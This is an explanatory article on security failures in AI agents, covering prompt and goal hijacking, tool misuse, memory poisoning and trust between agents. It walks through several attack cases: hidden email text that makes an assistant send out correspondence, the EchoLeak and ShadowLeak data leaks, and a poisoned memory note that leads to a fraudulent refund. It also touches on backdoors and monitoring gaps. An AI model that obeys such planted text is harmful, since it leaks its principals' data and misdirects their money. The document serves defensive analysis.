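# Delegated-trust vulnerabilities in AI agents: prompt and goal hijacking, tool misuse and poisoned memory

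## How an AI agent acts on borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading, planning, calling software tools and using the results to choose its next step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can also send an email, edit a file or make a payment. It acts for what security engineers call its principal, which may be a person, a company or another agent. An agent has no mailbox or bank account of its own, so it does all its work with access that a principal has lent it.

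An agent that acts on borrowed authority also has to trust what it reads, including documents, search results, its own old notes and messages from other agents. Delegated trust covers both the authority that the principal lends to the agent and the agent's trust in its sources, which is easier to overlook. An agent can pass every login and token check and still pay the wrong person because it relied on a text it should not have trusted. Prompt hijacking, goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning are the ways this happens.

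There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that the model decides for itself how to reach the goal rather than following a fixed script. This second property matters more for security because what an agent does next depends on what it has just read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers largely fix the workflow of ordinary software in advance, while an agent can choose its workflow according to the input.

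The model only produces text. A layer of ordinary software called the harness surrounds it. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the scaffold through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself.

Suppose an AI office assistant works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. It reads the department's mail, looks up invoices in company records, pays suppliers and keeps notes on each of them. It cannot access the bank directly, so it passes each payment to a separate payment agent, which holds the bank credentials. On Monday the accounts manager, who is the assistant's principal, asks it to pay the invoices due that week.

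### One cycle, from request to payment

The cycle starts with the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles it, and an office assistant would work similarly. The harness builds a list with general instructions and tool definitions near the top, followed by a note on the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's new request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

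The harness sends the list to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. On Monday the assistant's first output is a request to search the mailbox for invoices. The harness runs the search, adds the emails to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. In Codex each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so nothing is lost between steps. By the second step, the manager's request and a supplier's email are in the same text, perhaps a few hundred words apart. The model then requests the matching invoice records, reads them, and continues until it returns an answer instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

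Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the same loop as equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, updates its memory $M_t$, forms a plan $Z_t$ and draws an action $A_t$:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$$

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

Here $E_{t-1}$ is the feedback from the previous action, $\mu$ is whatever procedure updates the memory, and $\theta$ is the language model. The supplier's email enters as part of $O_t$. It affects the plan directly and the action through the plan, and it stays in $M_t$, where it can also affect later plans. No term in the equations represents who wrote the email. A harness can put that information into the text, as Codex does with its roles, but it is then more text for the model to read and weigh.

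A tool call is a short structured message containing a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. Developers used to write a separate connector for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* set out to solve this problem with MCP, an open standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. Once the company puts its invoice database behind an MCP server, any agent with an MCP client can find and query it. Anthropic has since given the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. In the release notes for its July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

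*Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks the tool, whereas in older software a person would have clicked a button. The model chooses partly by reading descriptions that the tool's supplier wrote. A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stress that these labels are hints, which a client must treat as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

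This is also where the agent borrows authority. When the model writes a request for invoice records, the harness or the server attaches a stored credential that belongs to the accounts department, so the model does not need to see a password. The database then handles the request as if it came from the department. Users can add some checks. In Anthropic's products, for example, they can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or never run. But Anthropic also found that people sometimes tune out approval requests when a task needs dozens of them. An accounts manager who had to confirm every mailbox search would soon stop using the assistant. The harness also may not limit what a tool does. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, but tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

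When the work is done, the assistant writes a note, say that this supplier wants the order number on every payment. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which is the context of the current session, from long-term memory, a store outside the model that the agent searches later. The note goes into long-term memory, and next month the harness finds it and adds it to the context as existing knowledge. In a long session, the origin of a statement can become unclear even sooner. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a summary. In an early implementation the model wrote that summary itself, so a supplier's words could come back as the assistant's own.

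To make the payment, the last step, the assistant sends the payment agent a message with a name, an amount and an account number. The payment agent does not see the emails those details came from. The assistant is the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task, and the payment agent is a sub-agent, which receives part of it. The payment agent's immediate principal is the assistant, whose principal is the manager, who acts for the company. Some systems record such a chain in delegated tokens, but the payment agent still has to trust the account number it is given.

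### What a login check establishes

Perimeter authentication means checks at the edge of a system, such as logins, tokens and network rules, that establish who is connecting. These checks are necessary, and they are getting better. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a client must verify which authorization server it is using before it exchanges a code for access, and it may not reuse one server's credentials at another. The new version also puts the tool's name in the header of every request, so that a gateway can allow or refuse the call without opening the message. The company could use that header to bar the assistant from the payment tool altogether, but not to tell a payment the manager wanted from one prompted by a stranger's email, because both requests come from the same client with the same token and name the same tool.

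A stolen password is a different problem because the thief logs in as the accounts manager, and the login check misidentifies who is connecting. A second factor might have stopped the thief. A login from an unfamiliar machine or at an odd hour might reveal the theft, and changing the password ends the access.

When an email misleads the assistant, the perimeter security check still correctly lets the assistant through, because its identity is genuine, it connects from its usual server during working hours, and it calls a tool it is supposed to call. Changing the password doesn't help, because the email is still in the mailbox and the assistant can read it again. The closest human parallel is a clerk who pays a forged invoice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering and less like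 crude attempts to override a program.

A June 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, points out that a tool call's arguments come from a model's reasoning, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments. It therefore requires MCP servers, which receive the calls, to treat every argument as untrusted, even when the caller has logged in properly.

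### The confused deputy

A version of this problem appeared in computer security long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could save its statistics there. The directory also held the billing records.

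A user of the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user had learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds that each fails. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse that one directory, but some users might have legitimate access to it. Checking for the billing file by name would miss every other sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when the staff added the permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had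 authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and "no way to keep them apart". In general, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for that file, and knowing its name would not give them access.

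Much of this also applies to the office assistant. It has authority over the company's money, people without that authority can send it text, and the payment system checks the assistant's permissions but not whose instructions it is following. The supplier has even less authority than Hardy's user, who at least had the right to run the compiler. The supplier can send the assistant text with nothing more than an email address to write to.

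The analogy is limited because an outsider can change an agent's behavior more than a user could change the compiler's. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so the user's text could set the name of an output file but could not make the compiler do a different job. The compiler's programmers also knew whether each line wrote statistics for the company or debugging output for the user, but they had no way to tell the operating system. An agent interprets language and works out the purpose of each step from a context that mixes the manager's words with the supplier's. Capabilities can still limit which accounts the assistant can pay, but they don't identify which sentence in the context expresses what the manager wants.

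*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. It argues that engineers can repair the classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from this one. It advises them to assume that someone who plants text in the model's input could do the worst that its tools allow, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

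### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

That title draws a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as parts of one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and predicts the next token from everything so far.

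Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trace the missing separation between instructions and data to the model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a conventional model, the word "pay" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the manager or from a supplier's email, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to treat it as an instruction or as data. Developers add markers to show where each part comes from and train models to respect them. The markers help, but they are tokens too, and the model learns what they mean from examples, as it learns everything else. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker largely by how a text sounds, even when the text is labelled otherwise.

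Zverev and colleagues partly remedied models' weakness at separating instructions from data by changing how the model represents the two. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, but the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a quarter-turn, replacing each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. The same word therefore has a different representation from the first layer on, depending on whether it appears in the instructions or the data. The team placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other, and scored each model on whether it followed the instruction in the first case and ignored it in the second. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of conventionally built versions of the same models. On one standard set of planted instructions, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and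 on a harder set it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange with no tools. Still, the results suggest that some of the weakness comes from a design choice that developers could change.

Even a perfect line between instructions and data would leave the office assistant exposed, because some of what it reads in documents should change what it does. If a supplier asks for the order number on the payment, the assistant should add it. An outsider can also attack without giving any instruction. Kim and colleagues list planting false data as a separate attack from planting instructions, and one of their examples is a false value in a financial transaction. An invoice with the wrong account number contains no command for the model to refuse. The manager has already told the assistant to pay, and the assistant has to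 get the account number from somewhere.

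## How the failures are classified and how well they are covered

Most failures that occur when an agent trusts text it shouldn't fall into five categories. Prompt hijacking, which research papers usually call indirect prompt injection, is steering an agent with instructions planted in content it reads. Goal hijacking is changing an agent's goal, or its record of the task, so that later steps serve another aim. Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool the agent has permission to call. Memory poisoning is placing false facts or instructions in storage that the agent later reads and trusts. A failure of trust between agents occurs when one agent acts on another's message, or on its claim to a role or permission, without checking it.

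These categories overlap because prompt hijacking is a method, memory is a place and tool misuse is a result. A single email can involve all three if it plants an instruction that an office assistant saves in its notes, causing the assistant to pay the wrong account the next month. Anyone counting attacks has to decide how to classify such a case, and the main published lists differ on this.

### The OWASP and Microsoft lists

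In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit foundation best known for its ranking of web security flaws, released a list of ten security risks for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05), memory and context poisoning (ASI06), insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08), human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) and rogue agents (ASI10). They say the risks are not theoretical and name a real incident for six of the ten. The four without one include ASI07 and ASI08, the two entries on agents misleading one another.

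Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* came out earlier, in April 2025. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, started with failures it had seen in the company's agents, had other Microsoft teams vet the list, and interviewed outside developers. The team sorted the failures by whether they harm security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or older AI problems that agents make worse. The new failures include taking over an agent, impersonating one agent to another, and manipulating the flow of work between agents. The older problems include memory poisoning, bypassing human approval, and "cross-domain prompt injection", Microsoft's term for prompt hijacking.

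Microsoft later called that first version largely forward-looking. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of red-team attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories. The table below includes the four that closely fit the five names, along with a fifth, session context contamination, in which data introduced early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning. The other two are visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, such as text too small for a person to read, and disclosure of an agent's tools and internal rules, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

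Matched by their descriptions, the lists line up roughly like this:

| Failure | OWASP entry | Microsoft, April 2025 | Microsoft, added June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt hijacking | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Cross-domain prompt injection | Visual attacks on computer-use agents |
| Goal hijacking | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Agent compromise, in part | Goal hijacking |
| Tool misuse | ASI02 Tool misuse; ASI04 where someone has tampered with the tool | Function compromise | MCP and plugin abuse; agentic supply chain compromise |
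| Memory poisoning | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Memory poisoning | Session context contamination |
| Failures of trust between agents | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication; ASI08 Cascading failures | Agent impersonation; flow manipulation | Inter-agent trust escalation |

The sources disagree most over the first two rows. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, as goal hijack, and none of their ten entries has prompt injection in its name. This may be because OWASP ranks prompt injection first in a separate list for language model applications. Microsoft treats prompt injection and goal hijacking separately. It found that its 2025 category of agent compromise did not sufficiently separate how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants, so it added a category for goal hijacking. This covers cases where instructions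 that look like part of the legitimate task quietly replace the agent's final goal, while the agent otherwise works as it should.

Microsoft's division is probably more useful to a defender. If an email tells the office assistant to forward the supplier list, a filter on incoming mail has a fair chance of spotting it. The filter is less likely to catch a series of ordinary-looking documents that gradually persuade the assistant that its job is to clear every outstanding invoice, including the disputed ones, because no single one contains much to detect.

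OWASP puts poisoned memory and poisoned context into one entry, while Microsoft separates effects that persist across sessions from those limited to the current one. OWASP's rogue agents entry covers misalignment and concealment by the agent itself, which may not involve an attacker.

### Sorting attacks by their cause

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to settle such questions with explicit rules. They screened 186 papers, advisories and incident reports available by July 2026, kept 98, and extracted 284 attacks, 452 safeguards and 660 links in which a source connects a particular safeguard to a particular attack.

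Their unit is the "atomic attack". Two attacks count separately only if they differ materially in cause or in the part of the system they target, or if a difference in access, delivery or activation changes the attack process itself. A new wording, a different victim model or a different aim is not enough. Instructions planted in a webpage and in an email can count as one attack, because both exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data.

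Each attack then goes into exactly one of eight classes, according to its decisive cause:

| Class | What decides it | Attacks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent takes data for instructions | 57 | 38 |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | Someone manipulates the tool's interface, such as its description | 70 | 21 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack cannot work without a poisoned memory or document store | 34 | 21 |
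| Multi-agent attacks | The attack depends on what agents pass to one another | 18 | 12 |
| Backdoors | A trigger sets off behavior that someone implanted earlier | 19 | 14 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attack exploits how the agent operates a screen or runs code | 24 | 10 |
| Skills and supply chain | The attack needs a reusable component, such as a package | 51 | 17 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attack changes the choice of goal, the state of the task or the planning | 11 | 4 |

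Some papers appear in several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98. The counts show what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. They also depend on the counting rule, which merges many variants of prompt injection. This is presumably part of why prompt injection has fewer counted attacks than the tool class, despite having by far the most papers.

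Goal manipulation looks badly neglected, with only four papers, partly because the class is defined narrowly. It excludes cases in which the agent simply follows a planted instruction. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives an example of goal hijacking in which an agent is asked to summarize an email thread but also forwards it to all contacts because of an instruction in one of the emails. Truong-Le and colleagues' rule would classify this as prompt injection.

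Tool misuse has no class of its own here. The tool class covers tampering with a tool's interface, so it excludes a case where a supplier tricks the office assistant into misusing a payment tool whose interface is intact. Truong-Le and colleagues have a separate field for the ability that an attack abused, and they also record the attacker's aim, where the harmful material entered and what event activated it.

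The sorting of attacks into eight classes is more reliable than the total count of 284. Two people coded the sources independently before a further step settled their differences. They chose the same class for 79% of the 159 attacks that could be compared. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was a respectable 0.75. They agreed much less on what counted as an attack. One coder listed 280 and the other 251, and only 164 of the 367 distinct entries appeared on both lists.

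The central rule is to classify each failure by the cause of the compromise. In one disputed case, someone had implanted a backdoor in an agent, and it took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder chose the tool class because the harm appeared there, and the other chose backdoors. The final ruling was for backdoors because the tool was only where the compromise took effect.

### A compound case

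Chu's hypothetical customer-service agent is a good test of these rules. A customer submits a receipt that contains an instruction, in text too small for a person to notice, to remember an exception to the refund policy. The agent handles the complaint normally and saves the exception in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note during another request, treats it as background information and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Chu later extends the example to a second agent that handles billing.

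This case could fall under prompt hijacking, memory poisoning, tool misuse or trust between agents. Under the rules of Truong-Le and colleagues, the first step is to decide whether it is one attack or several. It is one attack because a single piece of planted text leads all the way to the refund, and passing through several stages is not enough to split it.

The next step is to find the decisive cause. The refund tool worked as designed and nobody had altered its description, so the tool class is out, for the same reason as in the backdoor ruling. The billing agent doesn't make this a multi-agent attack, because the fraud would have worked without a second agent. That leaves prompt injection and memory poisoning. The case belongs under memory poisoning, even though the agent mistook a customer's text for an instruction, which is the mark of prompt injection. Under the rule, an attack counts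 as memory poisoning when the poisoned memory is indispensable. Nothing harmful happened until the agent recalled the note, and deleting it during those six weeks would have prevented the fraud.

The case is borderline, because the same rule excludes cases in which memory merely delivers an instruction, and arguably the note did only that. If the agent had approved the refund on the day it read the receipt, the case would clearly be prompt injection.

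An OWASP user could reasonably report the same case under ASI01, ASI02 or ASI06, and Microsoft would probably record two failures, since its red team often saw prompt injection and memory poisoning used together. Assigning one class per attack makes attacks easier to count, but the separate fields are more useful for defense because they show three points at which the company could have stopped the fraud: when the receipt arrived, when the agent wrote the note, and when it used the note to approve a payment.

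### Who calls these the largest blind spots

The claim that these failures are the largest blind spots in agent security has no clear single origin. Several organizations make weaker versions of it, and some of them have products to sell. Microsoft wrote in 2026 that it had created its taxonomy for a threat landscape that did not fit existing frameworks. It sells AI agents and the security software that monitors them, and its 2025 announcement ends by pointing readers to its security products. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that security changed forever once AI began taking actions. Their reviewers included staff of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle, and the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents. The reviewers also included experts from public bodies such as the US standards institute NIST. These commercial interests don't make the claim false,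 and companies with customers to protect also see attacks that academics don't.

Chu argues that the most harmful attacks are also the least studied. These are slow attacks on coordination between agents, on the supply of tools and models, and on oversight. The finding that they are understudied is based on a count of studies, but their severity is largely Chu's own judgement. One of Chu's three examples of severe but neglected attacks, the corruption of long-term memory, falls outside the neglected area in Chu's own scheme.

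"Blind spot" can also mean different things. A failure may be missing from the frameworks that companies consult. It may be in every framework but have no tested defense. Or it may be well known and have a tested defense, but leave no sign that a company's monitoring would pick up. The evidence is different for each.

### Gaps in the frameworks

All five failures appear in both the OWASP and Microsoft lists, although Microsoft gave goal hijacking its own category only in 2026. A list may include a failure but offer little help with it. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure how much such lists help. They wrote the study for Crew Scaler, a US organization awaiting charitable status, in response to a request for information from NIST.

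The researchers first compiled 86 chapters on how companies build multi-agent systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of these systems and explain how each differed from the known threats to single models. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed them, and the team organized the results into 193 main items in nine categories. The team then scored 16 security and governance frameworks on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate, indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

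An item counts as covered if it scores at least 2. There is no zero on the scale, so a framework that ignored every threat would still average 1. OWASP's agent list came first, covering 65.3% of the items, or 126 of 193. Only 28 of these scored 3, which leaves 98 with a score of 2 and 67 with a score of 1. Its average was therefore

$$\frac{28 \times 3 + 98 \times 2 + 67 \times 1}{193} \approx 1.80$$

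Even in the best framework, then, most of the coverage is indirect.

According to a caption in the study, no category has meaningful coverage from most of the 16 frameworks, which fits the data. The abstract instead states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which can't be right by the study's own definition of coverage. OWASP's 65.3% is a weighted average of its coverage in the nine categories, so it must cover more than half of at least one. Its category scores also support this, averaging 2.00 on the coupling of agents and tools, 2.12 on memory poisoning, 2.14 on injection and 2.16 on identity and provenance. An average of 2 requires at least as many items with a score of 3 as with a score of 1, which works out at more than half of the items covered in each of these categories.

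The category averages across all 16 frameworks only partly support the blind-spot claim. Non-determinism, meaning that an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, had the lowest average, 1.231. It makes passing a test once weak evidence, and it can cause trouble without an attacker. Data leakage was second lowest, at 1.340. A hijacked agent can leak data, but this category also includes leaks from the memory of graphics chips and from traffic patterns in a data center, which have little to do with misplaced trust. Exploitation of trust between agents was third lowest, at 1.369, which supports the claim. Memory poisoning had the highest average of the nine categories, 1.578, and the averages for injection and for agents and tools were in the middle.

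All of these figures are weaker because AI generated the threats. Nguyen and colleagues state that the items are plausible attacks derived from descriptions of systems, and need not match any confirmed flaw or real attack. The model was asked only for threats that differ from known ones, which probably led it to produce unusual ones. Every item also counts equally, whether or not anyone has ever observed it. Injection, the most studied attack, accounts for 7 of the 193 items, while non-determinism and data leakage account for 34 each. A framework that handled injection perfectly would therefore gain less than four percentage points of total coverage.

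Five items scored 1 in every framework. Three of them concern specialized planning algorithms, and another is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", and it is hard to imagine specific guidance for that. The study is useful as a rough ranking of the frameworks, but it can't show which threats most need attention.

### Gaps in tested defenses

There is stronger evidence that many defenses have not been tested. *Agents of Chaos* lists 660 links between a safeguard and an attack, but only 278 (42%) have a direct assessment of that safeguard against that attack. Truong-Le and colleagues rated protection as strong in 32 of the 278 (less than 5% of all 660 links), meaning that the safeguard addressed the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the conditions tested. They rated 107 as partial, because important ways around the defense remained, and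 139 as limited.

An untested safeguard may still work, and companies may have tested some of these without publishing the results. More than half of the 452 safeguards try to prevent an attack and another 31% try to detect one, while 14 repair the damage and only 2 deal with recovery afterwards. For the refund fraud, the literature therefore has plenty of advice on keeping the false note out of memory but little on finding every decision the note affected.

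These totals cover all eight classes, including backdoors and malicious packages. They show that agent security in general lacks tested defenses, but not that the five failures here are less well covered than the rest.

Chu compares these failures using the Layered Attack Surface Model, which divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, memory, use of tools, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. The model also sorts attacks into four groups by the delay between planting and harm. In the first three, the harm comes at once, later in the same session, or in a later session. The fourth covers slow drift with no single trigger and payloads that lie dormant, for example in the model's weights. Chu sorted 116 papers into the resulting grid of 28 cells.

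Seven cells have no defense. Three concern the underlying model, three concern dormant or drifting attacks on tools, coordination and the ecosystem, and one concerns ecosystem attacks that carry over from one session to another. Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven: the tool cell, the coordination cell and the cross-session ecosystem cell. That count may be too low, because Chu's table also lists papers in the three cells for the underlying model. It may also be too high, because Chu sorted every paper alone and allows for an error of one paper per cell, and two of the three cells counted contain a single paper.

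Coverage of the five failures varies across the grid. Prompt hijacking that acts immediately through a tool result falls in the best-defended cell, with four kinds of defense, while memory poisoning across sessions has three. But the grid records what defenses claim to cover, and Chu calls it an upper bound. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks in the survey tested an attack that lasted beyond one session, so as of April 2026 there was no standard way to check whether the claimed memory defenses work against attacks like the refund fraud.

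Chu also gives a proof that strength in one layer can't make up for an empty cell in another. Suppose that a defense $d$ reads only material from one layer, an attack $a$ places its payload only in a different layer, and the two layers have no material in common. Then the defense makes no difference:

$$\Pr[a \text{ detected with } d] = \Pr[a \text{ detected without } d]$$

This argument is correct, but it depends almost entirely on its assumptions. As Chu points out, many real attacks don't stay in one layer. The supplier's email reaches the office assistant as a tool result, enters the model as tokens and may end up in memory. A filter at any of those points could inspect it. The argument applies best to attacks that are confined to one layer, such as a backdoor in the model's weights, which a filter on incoming email can't inspect.

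### Gaps in monitoring

A company's chance of noticing an attack in progress depends a good deal on when the attack takes effect. Of the 57 prompt-injection attacks in *Agents of Chaos*, 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. The text and the action it causes are then usually close together in one log, and a monitor that checks both has a reasonable chance of connecting them. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 take effect only when the agent later retrieves the poisoned material, so a scan of the agent's behavior when it first read the material would find nothing wrong.

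Chu's refund case shows how little evidence such an attack leaves. The logs contain a routine complaint in the first session and a routine refund in the second. To find the fraud, an investigator would have to trace the refund exception to a note in memory and the note to a receipt from six weeks earlier, which requires a record of where each note came from. Harm within a single session can also be hard to see. Microsoft found that most of the systems its red team attacked had no way to analyze behavior across a whole session.

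In this sense, "blind spot" fairly describes poisoned memory and slow goal hijacking, but it fits a planted instruction that acts at once much less well. Calling even the first two the "largest" blind spot goes too far, because someone can at least find, read and delete a poisoned note. Chu points out that a backdoor in the model's weights leaves no entry in memory and causes no unusual behavior until its trigger appears. Even then, a monitor that doesn't know the trigger can't distinguish the resulting behavior from what the agent was meant to do.

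## Prompt hijacking through the content an agent reads

Prompt hijacking is the most studied of the five failures. An attacker can do it without an account or password, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

Suppose a stranger emails an invoice to the accounts department. Below the total, the stranger has added a paragraph in white text on a white background, with instructions to send the last month of supplier correspondence to an outside address. The mail server accepts the email because anyone may write to the department. When the office assistant searches the mailbox for invoices, the harness adds the text of this one to the context. A person who opened the email would see a blank space, but the model receives the hidden text regardless of its color. The model then has to continue a text that contains the general instructions, the manager's request and the stranger's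 paragraph. If it treats the paragraph as part of the job, it outputs a request to the email tool, which the harness runs with the department's credential. The harness then adds the result to the context as another completed step.

Anthropic gives a similar example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model. The company points out that the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed, and that includes most agents a company would want.

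The company can't do much to stop the email from arriving or entering the context, because reading strangers' invoices is the assistant's job. It can limit what the assistant can send, which reduces the damage but doesn't prevent the deception. Most research on the model itself therefore concerns the step in between, when the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

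The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to David C, people first reported the attack as a form of command execution, a familiar kind of software flaw, and took some time to realize that the problem was more fundamental.

Parameterised queries keep commands apart from data because the programmer fixes the command before any user data arrives. Processors can enforce a similar separation by marking a region of memory as data and refusing to run anything stored there. Some programs label every byte that came from a user and track the label through the computation, so that no labelled byte ends up in a command.

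None of these has an obvious counterpart inside a language model. The manager can't fix the whole command in advance, because "pay the invoices due this week" is incomplete until the assistant has read the invoices. Marking the email as data that must not run doesn't help either, because the model has no separate operation for running text. It uses the same computation to read an email it should summarize as to read a request it should obey.

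Labels fail because everything the model writes can depend on everything in its context. After the first outside email, the label would apply to all the assistant's later output, including the payments that the manager wanted. Programmers also can't strip out dangerous characters, as older websites did with quotation marks, because an ordinary sentence in any language can work as an instruction. Zverev and colleagues' rotated embeddings restore only part of the separation between instructions and data.

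Early reports of prompt injection mostly concerned people who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an application retrieves outside content, a third party can plant instructions in that content to attack the user. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on test applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. They also expected it to matter for future autonomous agents.

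### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that draws on a company's emails and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot leak that material by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, describes this as the first real attack of its kind on a deployed language model product that needed no click from the victim.

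The email arrived normally and stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it during the victim's session. The model then followed the email's instructions, collecting data from other material that Copilot could search on the user's behalf and writing that data into a web address. The software requested the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The victim did not click on or approve anything.

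Microsoft had defenses at several points along this path. A filter for planted instructions let the email through. Copilot also removed certain links from its answers, but it missed one way of writing them. A browser rule allowed requests only to approved sites, but the address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed the request on to the attacker. In Hardy's terms, the Teams service was a second confused deputy, because it used its approved status on behalf of an attacker who was not on the list.

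*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the two official severity ratings for the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Under both ratings, an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without any privileges. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and reported no known use of the flaw against customers. The public advisory appeared on June 11, 2025, about five months after the timeline in *EchoLeak* begins.

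An earlier flaw in the same product required more from the victim, who had to click a link before any data leaked. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher discovered in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in that link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, which stopped data from leaking that way but left the model just as likely to follow malicious instructions.

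In ShadowLeak, another case from 2025, the data leak was harder for the victim's company to detect. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. Because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers, the visit might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June, and again there is no public evidence of victims.

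### How often attackers succeed against current models

Early measurements used fixed test sets such as AgentDojo (2024). Better evidence came in 2026 from contests between human attackers and from automated attackers that learn from their failures.

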